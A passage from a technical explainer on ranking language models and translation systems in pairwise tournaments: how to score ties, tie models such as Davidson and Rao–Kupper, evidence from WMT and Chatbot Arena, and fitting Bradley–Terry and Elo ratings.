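Statisticians call this the adjacent-categories model, and with three outcomes it is the same as a model of ties that Davidson published in 1970. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, had already noted that fitting Davidson's model means finding the strengths at which each competitor's expected points equal its actual points, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the half-point in 1929, but only as a convention. He treated each match as two games and a tie as one win each.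 Szczecinski's contribution is to show that no other value can make the totals sufficient.

A 0–½–1 points total doesn't always capture all the information about strength in the results, because an organiser can choose the points but not how the outcomes behave. Under the cumulative-link model, which is also widely used, no points total is sufficient for matches with ties, and an estimate of strength has to use every result. Choosing between such models is a separate question about what ties mean. In a round-robin where neither side has an advantage, though, an organiser who accepts the adjacent-categories model can rank by points without fitting it, because the points give the same order as the fitted strengths.

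The condition on points also applies to finer verdict scales. On a five-grade scale, a tie must still be worth half a clear win, and a slight win and a slight loss must add up to one clear win. The win shares that Zhong and colleagues use (0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1) meet this condition, but (0, 0.4, ½, 0.6, 1) would too, so the condition doesn't determine how much a slight win should be worth.

The points rule in Italian volleyball meets the condition but is still a poor one. A match has six possible set scores, from 0–3 to 3–0, which earn a team 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 3 points respectively. Every match distributes three points, but a 3–0 win earns no more than a 3–1 win. When Szczecinski estimated the values from the results, the six outcomes were almost evenly spaced. Rankings under the league's rule agreed with the fitted strengths at an average τ of 0.963, compared with 0.993 for evenly spaced points.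 Even spacing also came close to the best fit in ice hockey. These results mildly support using evenly spaced points with a five-grade judge, but a language model's "slightly better" may not be equivalent to an overtime win. An organiser with enough data can estimate its value in the same way.

### What 0–1–3 rewards

Under 0–1–3, the total of a system that plays N matches can be written as

N + 1½ × (wins − losses) + ½ × (wins + losses).

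The middle term depends on wins minus losses, which also determines the ranking under 0–½–1. The last term adds half a point for every match that has a winner, whether the system wins or loses it. In the example above, B gets 18 points from the middle term and A gets 15. But A played 52 matches with a winner and B only 28, so the last term gives A 26 points and B 14, which puts A ahead.

Before 1981 the English football league gave two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss. *A time-dependent scoring system for soccer leagues* (2018) reports that three points for a win has been standard in all the main leagues since 1995 and was meant to promote attacking football. Whether it does so is still disputed, because it also gives a team that leads 1–0 a stronger reason to defend. In an ordinary tournament between text generators, the rule can't influence the answers, because the systems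 aren't given the rule and have already produced their answers when the organiser counts the points. At most, developers might adapt their next system to it.

An incentive makes more sense in contests where the competitors can agree on a draw. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), 15 language models played a war game in which two players can make peace. A win is worth three points, and peace counts as a draw, worth one. A player that accepts an ultimatum gets half a point and its opponent gets three, so a losing player has a reason to surrender. Only one of the 54 matches ended in peace, so the points for a draw had almost no effect on the ranking by points per match. Uneven opposition was a larger problem, as the models played between three and 15 matches each against different mixes of opponents.

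There is also a statistical argument for making a tie worth less than half a win. Szczecinski (2023), in *Why winning a soccer game is worth 5 points*, used a model that has an order of teams but no strengths. Whenever two teams meet, the better one wins, draws or loses with the same three probabilities, however far apart the teams are. For each team, the model gives the likelihood of its results if it were the best in the league. Sorting the teams by this likelihood is the same as sorting them by points, with a tie worth the following fraction of a win:

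(log P(tie) − log P(loss)) / (log P(win) − log P(loss)).

Suppose the better team wins 50% of the time, draws 27% and loses 23%. A draw is then worth about 0.21 of a win. The best team is only slightly more likely to draw than to lose, so a draw is almost as strong a sign as a loss that a team isn't the best. Szczecinski estimates from real football results that a win should be worth about five draws.

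This doesn't contradict the later result about half a win, because it concerns only which team is most likely to be the best. To find the team most likely to be the worst under the same model, the organiser adds up losses plus the same fraction of ties, so that ties count against a team. In the example with four systems and a tie worth a third of a win, A is the most likely to be the strongest, with 33⅔ points to B's 30⅔, but B is the least likely to be the weakest, with a penalty of 18⅔ to A's 23⅔. The two rankings are certain to agree only when a tie is worth half a win. The assumption that the gap between two teams doesn't matter is also hard to defend for text generators, which often range from very weak to very strong.

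In football, the choice of rule rarely changes much. Szczecinski recalculated 24 seasons of the English Premier League and found that going back to two points for a win would have changed the champion once, one of the top six twice, and one of the bottom three on three occasions. Football tables under 0–1–3 agree with fitted strengths at an average τ of 0.952 to 0.965, and tables under 0–½–1 agree perfectly. The model Szczecinski fitted in 2026 guarantees that perfect agreement, so the comparison doesn't show which rule is better. Tiwisina and Külpmann, whom he cites, provide better evidence. They used a different criterion and found that 0–1–2 explained the same seasons' results about 10% better than 0–1–3.

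Some organisers may still want to reward outright wins. Suppose a company plans to run several systems on each request and keep the best answer. A system that often produces the best answer is useful to it, and that system's bad answers do little harm because the company discards them. A would be more useful to this company than B. A company that plans to use a single system can't discard bad answers this way, so it may prefer B, which lost only eight of its 60 matches.

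Anyone who uses 0–1–3 with a language-model judge should check where the ties come from. If they mostly come from contradictory verdicts, as with Phi-4, each contradiction reduces the total points awarded in the match from three to two. Contradictions are more likely between answers of similar quality, so systems with many close rivals would lose points because of the judge's position bias.

### The dispute over ties at WMT

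In machine translation, WMT ranked systems for several years by the share of comparisons in which they were better than or equal to the other system. This score, called "≥ others", follows the wins-plus-ties rule. The organisers also published "> others", which counts only wins. *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation* (Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues, 2011) examined the English–Czech contest of 2010 and found that the two scores supported different conclusions. The table shows six of the entries, with all figures in percentages. The first two columns contain the published scores, and the others are calculated from them.

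| | Wins plus ties | Wins only | Ties | Wins plus half of ties | Wins ÷ (wins + losses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online B | 70.4 | 49.1 | 21.3 | 59.8 | 62.4 |
| CU-Bojar | 65.6 | 45.0 | 20.6 | 55.3 | 56.7 |
| UEdin | 62.2 | 39.6 | 22.6 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| PC-Trans | 62.1 | 49.4 | 12.7 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| CU-Tecto | 60.1 | 44.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 | 52.5 |
| Eurotrans | 54.0 | 39.3 | 14.7 | 46.7 | 46.1 |

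CU-Bojar was 3.5 points ahead of PC-Trans when ties counted as wins and 4.4 points behind when they counted for nothing. Each score was based on about 1,500 comparisons, so Bojar and colleagues doubted that chance explained the reversal. They pointed instead to the difference in ties. The makers of PC-Trans, a commercial system, had tuned it by hand over many years, using different resources from the other entrants, so its translations were more distinctive and tied less often. PC-Trans was also the only winner in 71 of its 385 groups of five translations, compared with 53 of 401 for CU-Bojar.

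Counting ties as wins favoured systems that resembled their rivals. Four similar entries in the 2011 contest, all related to the translation toolkit Moses, seemed to benefit from this. They beat CU-Tecto when ties counted as wins and lost to it when only wins counted. Hopkins and May (2013), in *Models of Translation Competitions*, illustrate the problem with two equally good systems, A and B. Each wins a third of their matches and they tie the remaining third, so both score 2/3. If an exact copy of B is then entered as a third system, B always ties with it, which raises B's score to the average of 2/3 and 1, or 5/6. A stays at 2/3, although neither system has changed.

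Counting only wins has the opposite fault, since B's score would fall from 1/3 to 1/6. If a tie counted as half a win, both systems would score 1/2 before and after the copy was added. The same problem can arise today if a tournament includes several versions of one language model.

Bojar and colleagues proposed ignoring ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses. This also gives A and B equal scores in the example with the copy. On the English–Czech data, it gives CU-Bojar 56.7% and PC-Trans 56.6%. Counting a tie as half a win puts PC-Trans ahead by only half a point. The large gaps in the published scores came almost entirely from the treatment of ties, and there was little reason in the data to call either system better.

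Lopez raised another objection to the new score in 2012. WMT only sampled the possible comparisons, so some systems met strong opponents more often than others did. In Lopez's example, A is better than B, B than C, and C than D, and the better system always wins. B meets A three times and C and D once each, so it wins two matches out of five. C meets A and B once each and D twice, so it wins two out of four. C therefore ranks above B, although B is better. There are no ties, so all the WMT scores give this same wrong ranking.

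A round-robin solves this problem because B and C meet every opponent equally often. But dividing wins by wins plus losses partly brings the problem back, because it drops ties, and some pairs tie more often than others. In the tournament with four systems above, matches against A make up 12 of B's 28 matches with a winner (43%), while matches against B make up 12 of A's 52 (23%). B's score therefore depends much more on its strongest opponent than A's does. The rule can also produce extreme scores from very little evidence, such as 100% for a system with one win and 59 ties.

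Lopez also tested the scores on 25 WMT contests from 2010 and 2011. For each pair of systems, he checked whether the ranking placed the one that had won more of their comparisons above the other. If it didn't, he counted the margin of wins as violations. The official score, wins plus ties, produced 1,140 violations, and counting only wins produced 1,215. The score that Bojar and colleagues proposed, which ignores ties, produced 979, 14% fewer than the official score. Lopez's own ranking had 396, but he had designed it to minimize violations, so it was bound to have the fewest.

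Lopez nevertheless advised against ignoring ties, because he didn't consider the improvement substantial. The advantage also varied between contests. In French–English in 2010, ignoring ties gave the most violations of the three methods, 118 compared with 107 for wins plus ties. In an Urdu–English contest in 2011, the rankings by wins plus ties and by wins only had a Spearman correlation of 0.19. Wins plus ties correlated much more closely with Lopez's own ranking (0.93) than wins only did (0.43).

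By 2012, WMT was publishing five different rankings for its English–German contest without saying which one to trust. Hopkins and May thought that more formulas wouldn't settle the argument. They considered Lopez's worry reasonable but pointed out that he hadn't shown how much it mattered in practice, which depends on how many comparisons there are and how unevenly they are distributed. They proposed judging each method by how accurately it predicted the chances of a win, a tie and a loss in comparisons it hadn't seen.

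Hopkins and May turned the score that ignores ties into a set of simple predictive models, which estimated each system's overall rates of wins, ties and losses without considering the strength of its opponents. Other models did consider opponents, and treated each system's quality as varying around a typical level from one translation to the next. These models predicted best on the data from 2010 and 2011, and they also coped better with careless judges. One of them, trained on verdicts from crowd workers, who agreed with one another only 46.6% of the time, predicted almost as well as a simple model trained on verdicts from experts, who agreed 65.8% of the time.

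On the 2012 data, the best simple models did about as well as those that considered opponents. By then WMT had stopped entering the human reference translation as a competitor. Assessors had nearly always preferred the reference, so in earlier years a system's score suffered if it happened to be compared with the reference often. The result suggests that Lopez's worry was justified while the reference was included, but mattered much less once it was removed. Hopkins and May compared different years rather than the same contest with and without the reference, so other changes may have contributed.

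## What a tie means and how to model it

A points rule treats every tie alike, but ties have several causes, and only some ties are evidence that two systems are equally good.

### Where ties come from

A tie can mean that two answers are equally good or equally bad. If both systems explain clearly and correctly why the sea is salty, they should tie, and many such ties suggest that the systems perform alike. If both systems invent a court case, neither should win, but a law firm choosing between them needs to know that both failed.

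Some inputs are so easy that they don't separate any of the systems. For example, a weak system and a strong one will both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

A judge may also be undecided because the difference is too small to notice or because it lacks the knowledge to recognize the difference. A judge that can't follow two proofs may call them equal even though one contains an error.

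Finally, the organiser may record a tie because the judge preferred a different answer when the order was swapped. This explains most of the averages near 50% that Xu and colleagues got from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which usually strongly favoured a different answer in each order.

A single "tie" label doesn't show why two systems tied, and the points are the same whatever the reason. Suppose A and B tie on 12 of 20 inputs. If both gave good answers to all 12, a company could buy the cheaper system. If both failed on all 12, it might want neither. If the judge contradicted itself on all 12, the company needs a better judge.

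Organisers can distinguish the causes of ties with little extra work. They can offer the judge separate labels for "both good" and "both bad", while still counting each as half a win, and store the verdict from each presentation order to identify ties caused by contradictory verdicts. In a round-robin, they can also count how many pairs tied on each input. With ten systems, every input produces 45 matches, and an input with 43 ties was probably too easy, too hard or beyond the judge's ability. To find out which, the organiser can read a few of the answers, or add a deliberate error to one and see whether the judge notices.

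Chatbot Arena gave visitors separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains that, as of 2024, the site's ranking method treated a tie as half a win and half a loss. Research on the votes often uses only one category of tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, for example, records every vote as a win, a loss or a draw, so its results can't show whether easy prompts led to "tie" and hard ones to "both are bad".

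Ties make up 20.4% of the 1.37 million votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed, but 30% to 40% of the votes in the three smaller collections in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. The collections contain different prompts and systems, which could explain the gap, but so could a different treatment of "both are bad" votes. The combined figures can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

### Four simple treatments

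Many rankings rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength and does not allow for ties. A system of strength 4 has four-to-one odds of beating a system of strength 1. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (Newman, 2022) sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, so that each system's strength is its odds of beating an average opponent. To use the model on data with ties, an organiser must first convert the ties into something else.

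Suppose A and B play 70 matches, of which A wins 40, B wins 10 and 20 are ties. The usual treatments give quite different odds:

| Treatment | Wins for A | Wins for B | Estimated odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 50 | 20 | 2.5 to 1 |
| A full win each | 60 | 30 | 2 to 1 |
| Drop the match | 40 | 10 | 4 to 1 |
| Forbid ties, so an undecided judge guesses | about 50 | about 20 | about 2.5 to 1 |

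Counting a tie as half a win for each system measures how the two systems share the points. Dropping ties instead gives the odds of winning a match that has a winner. Counting a tie as a full win for each system turns 70 matches, 20 of them tied, into 90 results, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

Forbidding ties adds noise. If the judge guesses on the 20 matches it can't decide, A's total will still be about 50 on average, but the guesses alone give it a standard deviation of 2.2 wins. The organiser would need about 54% more matches to estimate A's share as precisely as by scoring ties as half wins. A forced choice also doesn't prevent ties that come from contradictory verdicts.

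In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) quote Rao and Kupper's complaint from 1967 that leaving ties out of a model wastes some of the information they contain. Developers who train language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers face the same problem, because they often discard pairs whose answers are similar in quality. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that adding such pairs to the standard training method made translations and summaries worse, but this harm disappeared when they labelled the pairs as ties and used a method that gave ties their own probability.

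The way near-even preferences are treated may hardly affect the order of the systems. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 systems from GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences in three ways. They used the probabilities directly, gave a full win to whichever answer was above 50%, or called a tie when the average was between 47.5% and 52.5%. The rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena's at a τ of 0.684, 0.663 and 0.674 respectively. Twenty systems form 190 pairs, so 30, 32 and 31 of them were in the opposite order to the Arena's. A difference of one or two pairs is too small to show that any method is better.

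### Letting the judge declare a tie

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a judge does better when it may answer "tie". GPT-4-Turbo wrote out its reasoning and compared three closely matched systems on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval. When it had to choose a winner, there were 301 prompts on which swapping the order of the outputs changed none of its three preferences. With a tie option, this number fell to 210. The number of prompts with non-transitive preferences, which don't fit any ranking of the three systems, rose from 47 to 92.

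The researchers concluded that the tie option increases both position bias and non-transitivity, but both results depend partly on definitions. They called a preference consistent if it stayed on the same side of 50% in both orders. Read literally, this definition excludes a judge that answers "tie" in both orders, even though that judge is consistent.

The definition of non-transitivity is also broad. Three matches with three possible outcomes each can end in 27 ways, of which 13 fit a ranking with shared places and 14 don't. Only two of those 14 are cycles. Another six have two ties and one win, such as when A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C.

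A judge can produce this last pattern without contradicting itself. If A is slightly better than B, and B slightly better than C, the judge may miss both small differences but notice the larger one between A and C. In the remaining six patterns, A beats B and B beats C, but A ties with C. These are harder to explain by the judge missing small differences, though they aren't circles either.

Counting close calls as ties therefore increases non-transitivity even when the judge's answers stay the same. When the judge was forced to choose, treating averages from 47.5% to 52.5% as ties raised the number of non-transitive prompts from 47 to 153. Under the same rule, the judge with a tie option had 144. When the judge's prompt also included a checklist of criteria, the tie option raised the number from 52 to 139 without this rule and from 177 to 193 with it. The experiment gives some reason to avoid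 a tie option with this judge, but it doesn't show that the option produced more true circles.

### The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models

Instead of converting ties into wins, an organiser can use a model that gives ties their own probability. The two best-known models date from 1967 and 1970, and both extend the Bradley–Terry model with one extra parameter, ν. Let a and b be the strengths of systems A and B. In the Rao–Kupper model,

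P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)

P(B wins) = b / (νa + b)

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(νa + b)).

Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive very small differences. In each match, the judge perceives the difference between systems A and B with some random error, and picks a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold, η. The parameter ν equals e^η, so a less sensitive judge has a larger ν. When ν is 1, the threshold is zero and ties disappear. A's chance of beating B is the same as its chance, without ties, of beating an opponent ν times as strong as B.

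In the Davidson model,

P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(B wins) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)).

Davidson wanted A's chance of winning divided by B's to equal a/b, whether or not ties are possible. The Rao–Kupper model doesn't have this property. He also made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning, which is where the square root comes from. The parameter ν, which is zero or greater, sets how common ties are, and there are no ties when it is zero.

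For two equally strong systems, the chance of a tie is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) in the Rao–Kupper model. In the Davidson model it is ν/(2 + ν), as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) note in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. A Rao–Kupper ν of 2 and a Davidson ν of 1 therefore both give equal systems a one-in-three chance of a tie. The models diverge as the gap in strength grows:

| Strengths of A and B | Davidson, ν = 1: A wins, tie, B wins | Rao–Kupper, ν = 2: A wins, tie, B wins |
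|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 4 and 1 | 57%, 29%, 14% | 67%, 22%, 11% |
| 16 and 1 | 76%, 19%, 5% | 89%, 8%, 3% |

If A has strength 4 and B has strength 1, the square root of their product is 2, so the Davidson model puts the chances of a win for A, a tie and a win for B in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The chance of a tie is 2/7, or 29%. In the Rao–Kupper model, A's chance of winning is 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3 and B's is 1/(8 + 1) = 1/9, which leaves 2/9, or 22%, for a tie.

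The proportions 4 : 2 : 1 also match the 70 matches in the earlier example. If the Davidson model is right, dropping the ties recovers the true ratio of strengths, four to one, though it wastes data. Under the Rao–Kupper model, A would win six times as often as B when the ratio of strengths is four to one, so dropping ties would exaggerate the gap.

Parameter values in the Davidson model aren't always comparable between papers. Chen, Yang and colleagues write 2ν where Ameli and colleagues write ν, so when ν is 1, equal systems tie half the time in the first notation and a third of the time in the second.

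In a balanced round-robin, the Davidson model ranks systems in the same order as points with a tie worth half a win, and Firth and colleagues note that this holds for any value of ν. Fitting the model is therefore useful mainly for predicting results or comparing systems that faced different opponents. The Rao–Kupper model, a cumulative-link model, can rank systems in a different order from points.

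### Pairs that tie more often than others

Both models assume that pairs of systems with the same ratio of strengths tie equally often. Ameli and colleagues tested this on votes from Chatbot Arena up to September 2024, which covered 129 systems and 3,455 different pairs. With one tie parameter for the whole data set, both models had errors of more than 10% in fitting ties.

A separate tie parameter for each pair would fit the past votes better but would mean estimating 3,455 extra numbers. Ameli and colleagues instead built each pair's parameter from contributions by its two systems. In their factored tie model,

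η(A, B) = g(A) · φ(B) + g(B) · φ(A).

Each g is a list of numbers that the model estimates for a system, and each φ is a list of the same length that a formula fixes in advance. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The resulting η replaces the single threshold in the Rao–Kupper model, and e^η replaces ν in the Davidson model. The model has 1,290 tie parameters with lists of 10 numbers and 2,580 with lists of 20.

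The paper reports that this reduced errors on ties about a hundredfold. That figure appears to refer to each system's total share of ties across all its opponents. The improvement for individual pairs was much smaller. The table below shows the Rao–Kupper model's typical error in the number of ties per pair, with more weight on pairs that met often.

| Tie parameters | Error on the votes used for fitting | Error on votes held back for testing |
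|---|---|---|
| One for all pairs | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| Lists of 10 numbers | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| Lists of 20 numbers | 16.8 | 66.4 |

The lists of 20 cut the error on the fitted votes to about a sixth but were hardly better than a single parameter on new votes, because the model had so many parameters that it overfitted noise in the data. Lists of ten halved the error on new votes, so tie rates seem to differ between pairs in a way that strength alone doesn't explain. The Davidson model gave similar results, with test errors of 70.0, 31.4 and 73.4.

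Better predictions of ties barely changed the ranking. Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 models, some of which did not model ties, and any two of the rankings agreed at a τ of at least 0.96. At most about 2% of pairs therefore changed order between two rankings, mainly among the weaker systems. Allowing for correlations between systems affected the ranking more than the treatment of ties did.

A round-robin usually has too few pairs for a model that describes each system's ties with a list of numbers. With 22 systems and ten numbers each, the model would need 220 tie parameters for 231 pairs. A table of each pair's tie rate is easier to read and will show whether particular systems tie unusually often.

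The Davidson model also did badly in an earlier comparison, in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (Wainer, 2022). Wainer ranked programs that sort data into categories, treating each data set as a match. He called a tie when the difference in accuracy was small compared with its variation between test runs. The largest comparison covered 16 programs on 132 data sets.

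Wainer then checked how often the actual results fell within each fitted model's 90% prediction interval. In the largest comparison, 95% of results fell within it when a tie counted as a full win for both sides, 92% when it counted as half a win each, and 85% when he dropped ties. With the Davidson model, only 38% did. Wainer called this unexpected, since the Davidson model is the only one of the four designed for ties.

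The comparison is less damaging to the Davidson model than it looks, because the four methods fit different data. The Davidson model has to predict both wins and ties, while the others predict only wins, after some have been added or removed. For this reason, Ameli and colleagues warn against comparing likelihoods between models with two outcomes and models with three. Wainer's second measure of fit is also based on likelihoods, so the same objection applies.

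The model may also contain a mistake. Wainer presents the Davidson formula for the overall chance of winning as the chance of winning when there is no tie. This may be only a slip in the notation, but a program that applied the formula to matches without ties would predict too few wins. The poor fit could also arise because some pairs of programs tied unusually often, as some pairs did on Chatbot Arena. Whatever the cause, it is a reason to check a tie model's predictions before relying on them.

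### Ties on easy inputs

If strength doesn't explain why some matches end in a tie, the inputs might. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (October 2025) tested this on three collections of votes from Chatbot Arena: 106,000 votes on 55 text systems, 24,000 on 13 systems that search for information, and 30,000 on 17 systems that also read images.

The researchers went through each collection in chronological order and predicted each result from the ratings so far. They used Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and a version of Bradley–Terry that updates after every match. All four systems normally move two ratings closer together after a draw. In the experiment, the researchers skipped these updates but still predicted draws as well as wins and losses.

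Skipping rating updates for ties improved predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of rating system and collection. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. The absolute gains were modest, and the largest was for Elo on the systems that read images, where accuracy rose from 42.8% to 45.1%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data.

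To see which prompts led to draws, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while intermediate ratings made no clear difference. If a typical prompt produces a draw 35% of the time, a ratio of 1.37 means about 48%, so even the easiest prompts would often produce a winner.

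By contrast, draws were about as likely between systems with very different ratings as between systems with similar ones. Even in the tenth of votes with the widest rating gaps, the draw rate was 0.89 to 0.96 times the usual rate. The researchers concluded that draws depend more on the prompt than on whether the systems are equally good.

This result is weaker evidence against the tie models than it seems, because the systems in the collection were fairly close in strength. Excluding draws, even the most accurate rating system picked the winner in only 62% of the votes on text systems. If two equal systems tie 35% of the time, and the favourite in another pair wins 70% of the matches that have a winner, the Davidson model predicts ties in 33% of that pair's matches and the Rao–Kupper model predicts 32%. These rates are 0.94 and 0.92 times the rate for equal systems, about the same as the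 researchers found for the widest gaps. Testing whether the models are wrong would require pairs with much larger gaps.

The better predictions don't prove that draws carry no information. If the Davidson model is right, the matches with a winner are enough to estimate the strengths correctly, though less precisely than with the draws included. The experiment also measured how well the ratings predicted the next vote, not how well they ranked the systems.

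### Easy inputs in a round-robin

In an open arena, easy prompts can distort the ranking because different systems receive different prompts. Suppose X and Y are equally good and each wins 70% of the points on hard prompts, while every easy prompt ends in a tie. If half of X's prompts are easy but only a tenth of Y's are, X scores 60% overall and Y scores 68%. Ignoring the ties would correctly rank them as equal.

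In a round-robin, every pair faces the same inputs. If 30 of 100 inputs are so easy that every match on them is a tie, each system gets half a point from each of those matches. A system with a win rate of 70% on the other inputs finishes with 64% overall, and one with 60% finishes with 57%. The gap shrinks from ten percentage points to seven, but the order stays the same. The main reason for ignoring draws in an arena therefore doesn't apply here.

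Dropping individual ties would also bring back the problem of uneven opposition, because many inputs are easy for only some of the systems. Suppose nine of ten systems answer a question equally well and the tenth gets it wrong. The nine tie all 36 matches among themselves, and the tenth loses all nine of its matches. Dropping the ties would leave each of the nine with only one match on this input, against the same weak opponent.

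To shorten the test, an organiser can safely remove an input for all systems if every pair tied on it. This changes the win rates but not the order by points. Removing an input on which most pairs tied is riskier, because the few matches with a winner may show which systems fail at a basic task.

Ties may also depend more on how close two systems are in quality when language models judge them than when Arena's visitors do. Xu and colleagues found that both their judges were generally most consistent when comparing the two systems furthest apart in quality. Dropping ties that come from contradictory verdicts would therefore discard some evidence that two systems are close.

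## Fitting ratings, and results that run in a circle

A points total shows where a system finished, but not its chance of beating a particular rival. Ratings give an estimate of that chance, provided that a single number per system can describe the results.

### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model

If system A has strength a and system B has strength b, the Bradley–Terry model gives A this chance of winning a match without ties:

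P(A beats B) = a / (a + b).

The natural logarithm of the strength is often more convenient, because the chance then depends only on the difference between two numbers. If the log-strengths are α and β,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − α)).

To fit the model, an organiser looks for the strengths that make the actual results most probable. At those strengths, every system's expected number of wins equals its actual number. In general, no formula gives them directly, but Zermelo's 1929 procedure finds them by repetition. Every system starts with a strength of 1. The organiser calculates each system's expected points from the current strengths, multiplies each strength by actual points divided by expected points, and repeats with the new strengths.

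In the tournament used above to compare points rules, A scored 35 points from 60 matches, B 36, C 26½ and D 22½, with a tie counting as half a win. When all the strengths are 1, every system should score 30. A's strength therefore rises to 35/30 = 1.17 and B's to 1.20, while C's falls to 0.88 and D's to 0.75. With these strengths A should score 33.4, which is still less than 35, so the second round raises A to 1.22. The changes shrink from round to round. After rescaling, so that the geometric mean is 1, the final values are:

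| | Points | Strength | Log-strength | Elo scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | 36 | 1.36 | 0.31 | 1554 |
| **A** | 35 | 1.29 | 0.26 | 1545 |
| **C** | 26½ | 0.84 | −0.18 | 1469 |
| **D** | 22½ | 0.68 | −0.39 | 1433 |

Newman proves that a slightly different update reaches the same strengths. If system i has strength πᵢ and has beaten system j wᵢⱼ times, the new strength is

πᵢ′ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼπⱼ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) ÷ Σⱼ wⱼᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ).

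The numerator adds up the system's wins, giving more weight to wins over strong opponents, and the denominator adds up its losses, giving more weight to losses to weak ones. This method was over a hundred times faster than Zermelo's procedure on some data sets. With a few dozen systems, both finish almost instantly.

The last column of the table uses the scale of chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

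P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Multiplying a log-strength by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7) and adding 1500 converts it to a rating. The 1500 is arbitrary, since only differences between ratings matter. Xu and colleagues print the conversion as 400 log₁₀ β, where β is already a log-strength. Used literally, this formula takes the logarithm twice and gives an error for every system with a negative log-strength. Leaderboards often call such numbers Elo ratings even when they come from a Bradley–Terry fit rather than Elo's method of updating ratings after each match.

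The model fits the example well. B's rating is 121 points higher than D's, so the model predicts that B will take 66.7% of the match points between them, and B took 67.5%. The largest error among the six pairs is for A and B, where the model predicts 48.7% for A and A took 50%.

### Why points and ratings give the same order

The ratings put the four systems in the same order as the points, which always happens in a complete round-robin with a tie worth half a win. If the fit makes B stronger than A, B has a better chance than A against each of the other systems, and is favored when the two meet. Both play the same opponents equally often, so B's expected total is higher than A's. The fit makes expected totals equal actual totals, so B must have scored more points. By the same reasoning, if the fit makes them equally strong, they have equal points.

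The argument assumes only that a stronger system has a better chance against every opponent, so it doesn't depend on the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. Szczecinski shows that the order therefore stays the same for a family of models and starting assumptions. Zermelo and, later, Ford had already proved this result for matches without ties. Fitting ratings to a complete round-robin adds a scale and a prediction for each pair, but it can't change the final order.

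That guarantee no longer holds when matches are missing. Suppose a fault deletes all 20 matches between B and D, which gave B its best results. A still has 35 points from 60 matches, a win rate of 58.3%. B now has 22½ points from 40 matches, or 56.3%, and falls behind A. A new fit keeps B ahead, with a log-strength of 0.29 to A's 0.26, because it adjusts for the fact that B's missing matches were against the weakest opponent. Discarding matches with contradictory verdicts creates a similar imbalance.

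Szczecinski measured the effect of uneven schedules in sports leagues by comparing the order by points with the order by fitted strength for every pair of teams with different points totals. The two orders matched for all 33,254 pairs from football and volleyball leagues with balanced schedules. In the NHL, the ice hockey league, they differed for 1.0% of pairs in seasons when teams met two to four times, and for 3.2% in seasons when some teams never met and others met eight times. The teams whose order changed were usually almost level, with a median gap of 0.4 points, compared with 7.0 for all pairs. Losing a few matches at random should therefore change a tournament's ranking little, but an open arena's schedule is far more uneven than the NHL's.

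### A system that never loses

If A wins all 60 of its matches, no finite strength fits its results best. Any finite strength predicts fewer than 60 wins, so a higher one always fits better, and Zermelo's procedure keeps raising it. Newman's update gives an infinite strength in a single step, because A has no losses and the denominator is therefore zero.

The same can happen to a group. Suppose A and B split their matches with each other but win every match against C and D. The model can still compare A with B, and C with D, but the gap between the two groups is infinite. Butler and Whelan cite Ford's 1957 condition that the estimates are finite only if the systems can't be divided into two groups, one of which won every match against the other. They check this by following chains of wins. If a chain leads from A to D, as when A beat C and C beat D, but none leads back from D to A, the fitted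 chance of A beating D is 100%. They set aside the matches between such pairs and estimate the remaining strengths as usual. If ties count as half a win, one tie between two groups is enough to link them, because each group then has half a win against the other.

Most organisers prefer to add a prior, an assumption about the systems' strengths made before any match. Newman suggests treating every chance of beating an average opponent, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. This is the same as giving each system one extra win and one extra loss against an imaginary opponent of strength 1. If A has won 60 matches out of 60 and its opponents all have a strength of 1, its odds of beating any one of them become 61 to 1, which puts it 714 Elo points above them. With 600 wins out of 600, the lead would be 1,112 points. Because the lead depends on the number of matches as well as on A, the organiser should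 print the unbeaten record next to the rating. The prior doesn't affect the order in a complete round-robin.

Perfect records are unlikely between leading systems over hundreds of inputs. They are more likely in a small trial, in results for a single category, or when the organiser includes a very weak system as a check.

### Elo ratings and the order of matches

Arpad Elo's method was designed for chess, where players improve and decline. It updates both ratings after each match:

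new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result).

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, and K controls how much each result changes the ratings. If two systems rated 1500 meet and K is 32, the winner gains 16 points and the loser loses 16.

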